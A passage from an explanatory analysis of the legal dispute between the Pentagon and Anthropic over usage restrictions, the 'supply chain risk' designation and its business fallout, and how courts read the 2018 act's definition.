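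Even a well-drafted restriction probably would not have satisfied Hegseth. At the February meeting he called Anthropic's concerns understandable and did not dispute its technical judgement. He objected to a private company having any say over lawful operations, and the restriction would still have given Anthropic one. No definition of reliability could have resolved the disagreement about surveillance either. The conflict was mainly over who ought to have the final say, which a test result cannot show.

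But the label "supply chain risk" did harm of its own. According to Lin's order, more than 100 business customers expressed fear or doubt to Anthropic about dealing with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. Trump's and Hegseth's public attacks must have contributed too. But if the Pentagon had just let its agreement with Anthropic expire, a company selling software to a food regulator would have had little reason to worry.

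The wording of the law mattered even more. Lin relied on the word "adversary", which is missing from the definition in the 2018 act. The D.C. Circuit's majority read "manipulate" in that definition broadly, but Henderson thought the definition required deception. Congress could settle that question by adding "covertly" to the act. The Pentagon could then no longer use the act against a supplier merely for insisting on its published terms, but it could still refuse to buy from that supplier.
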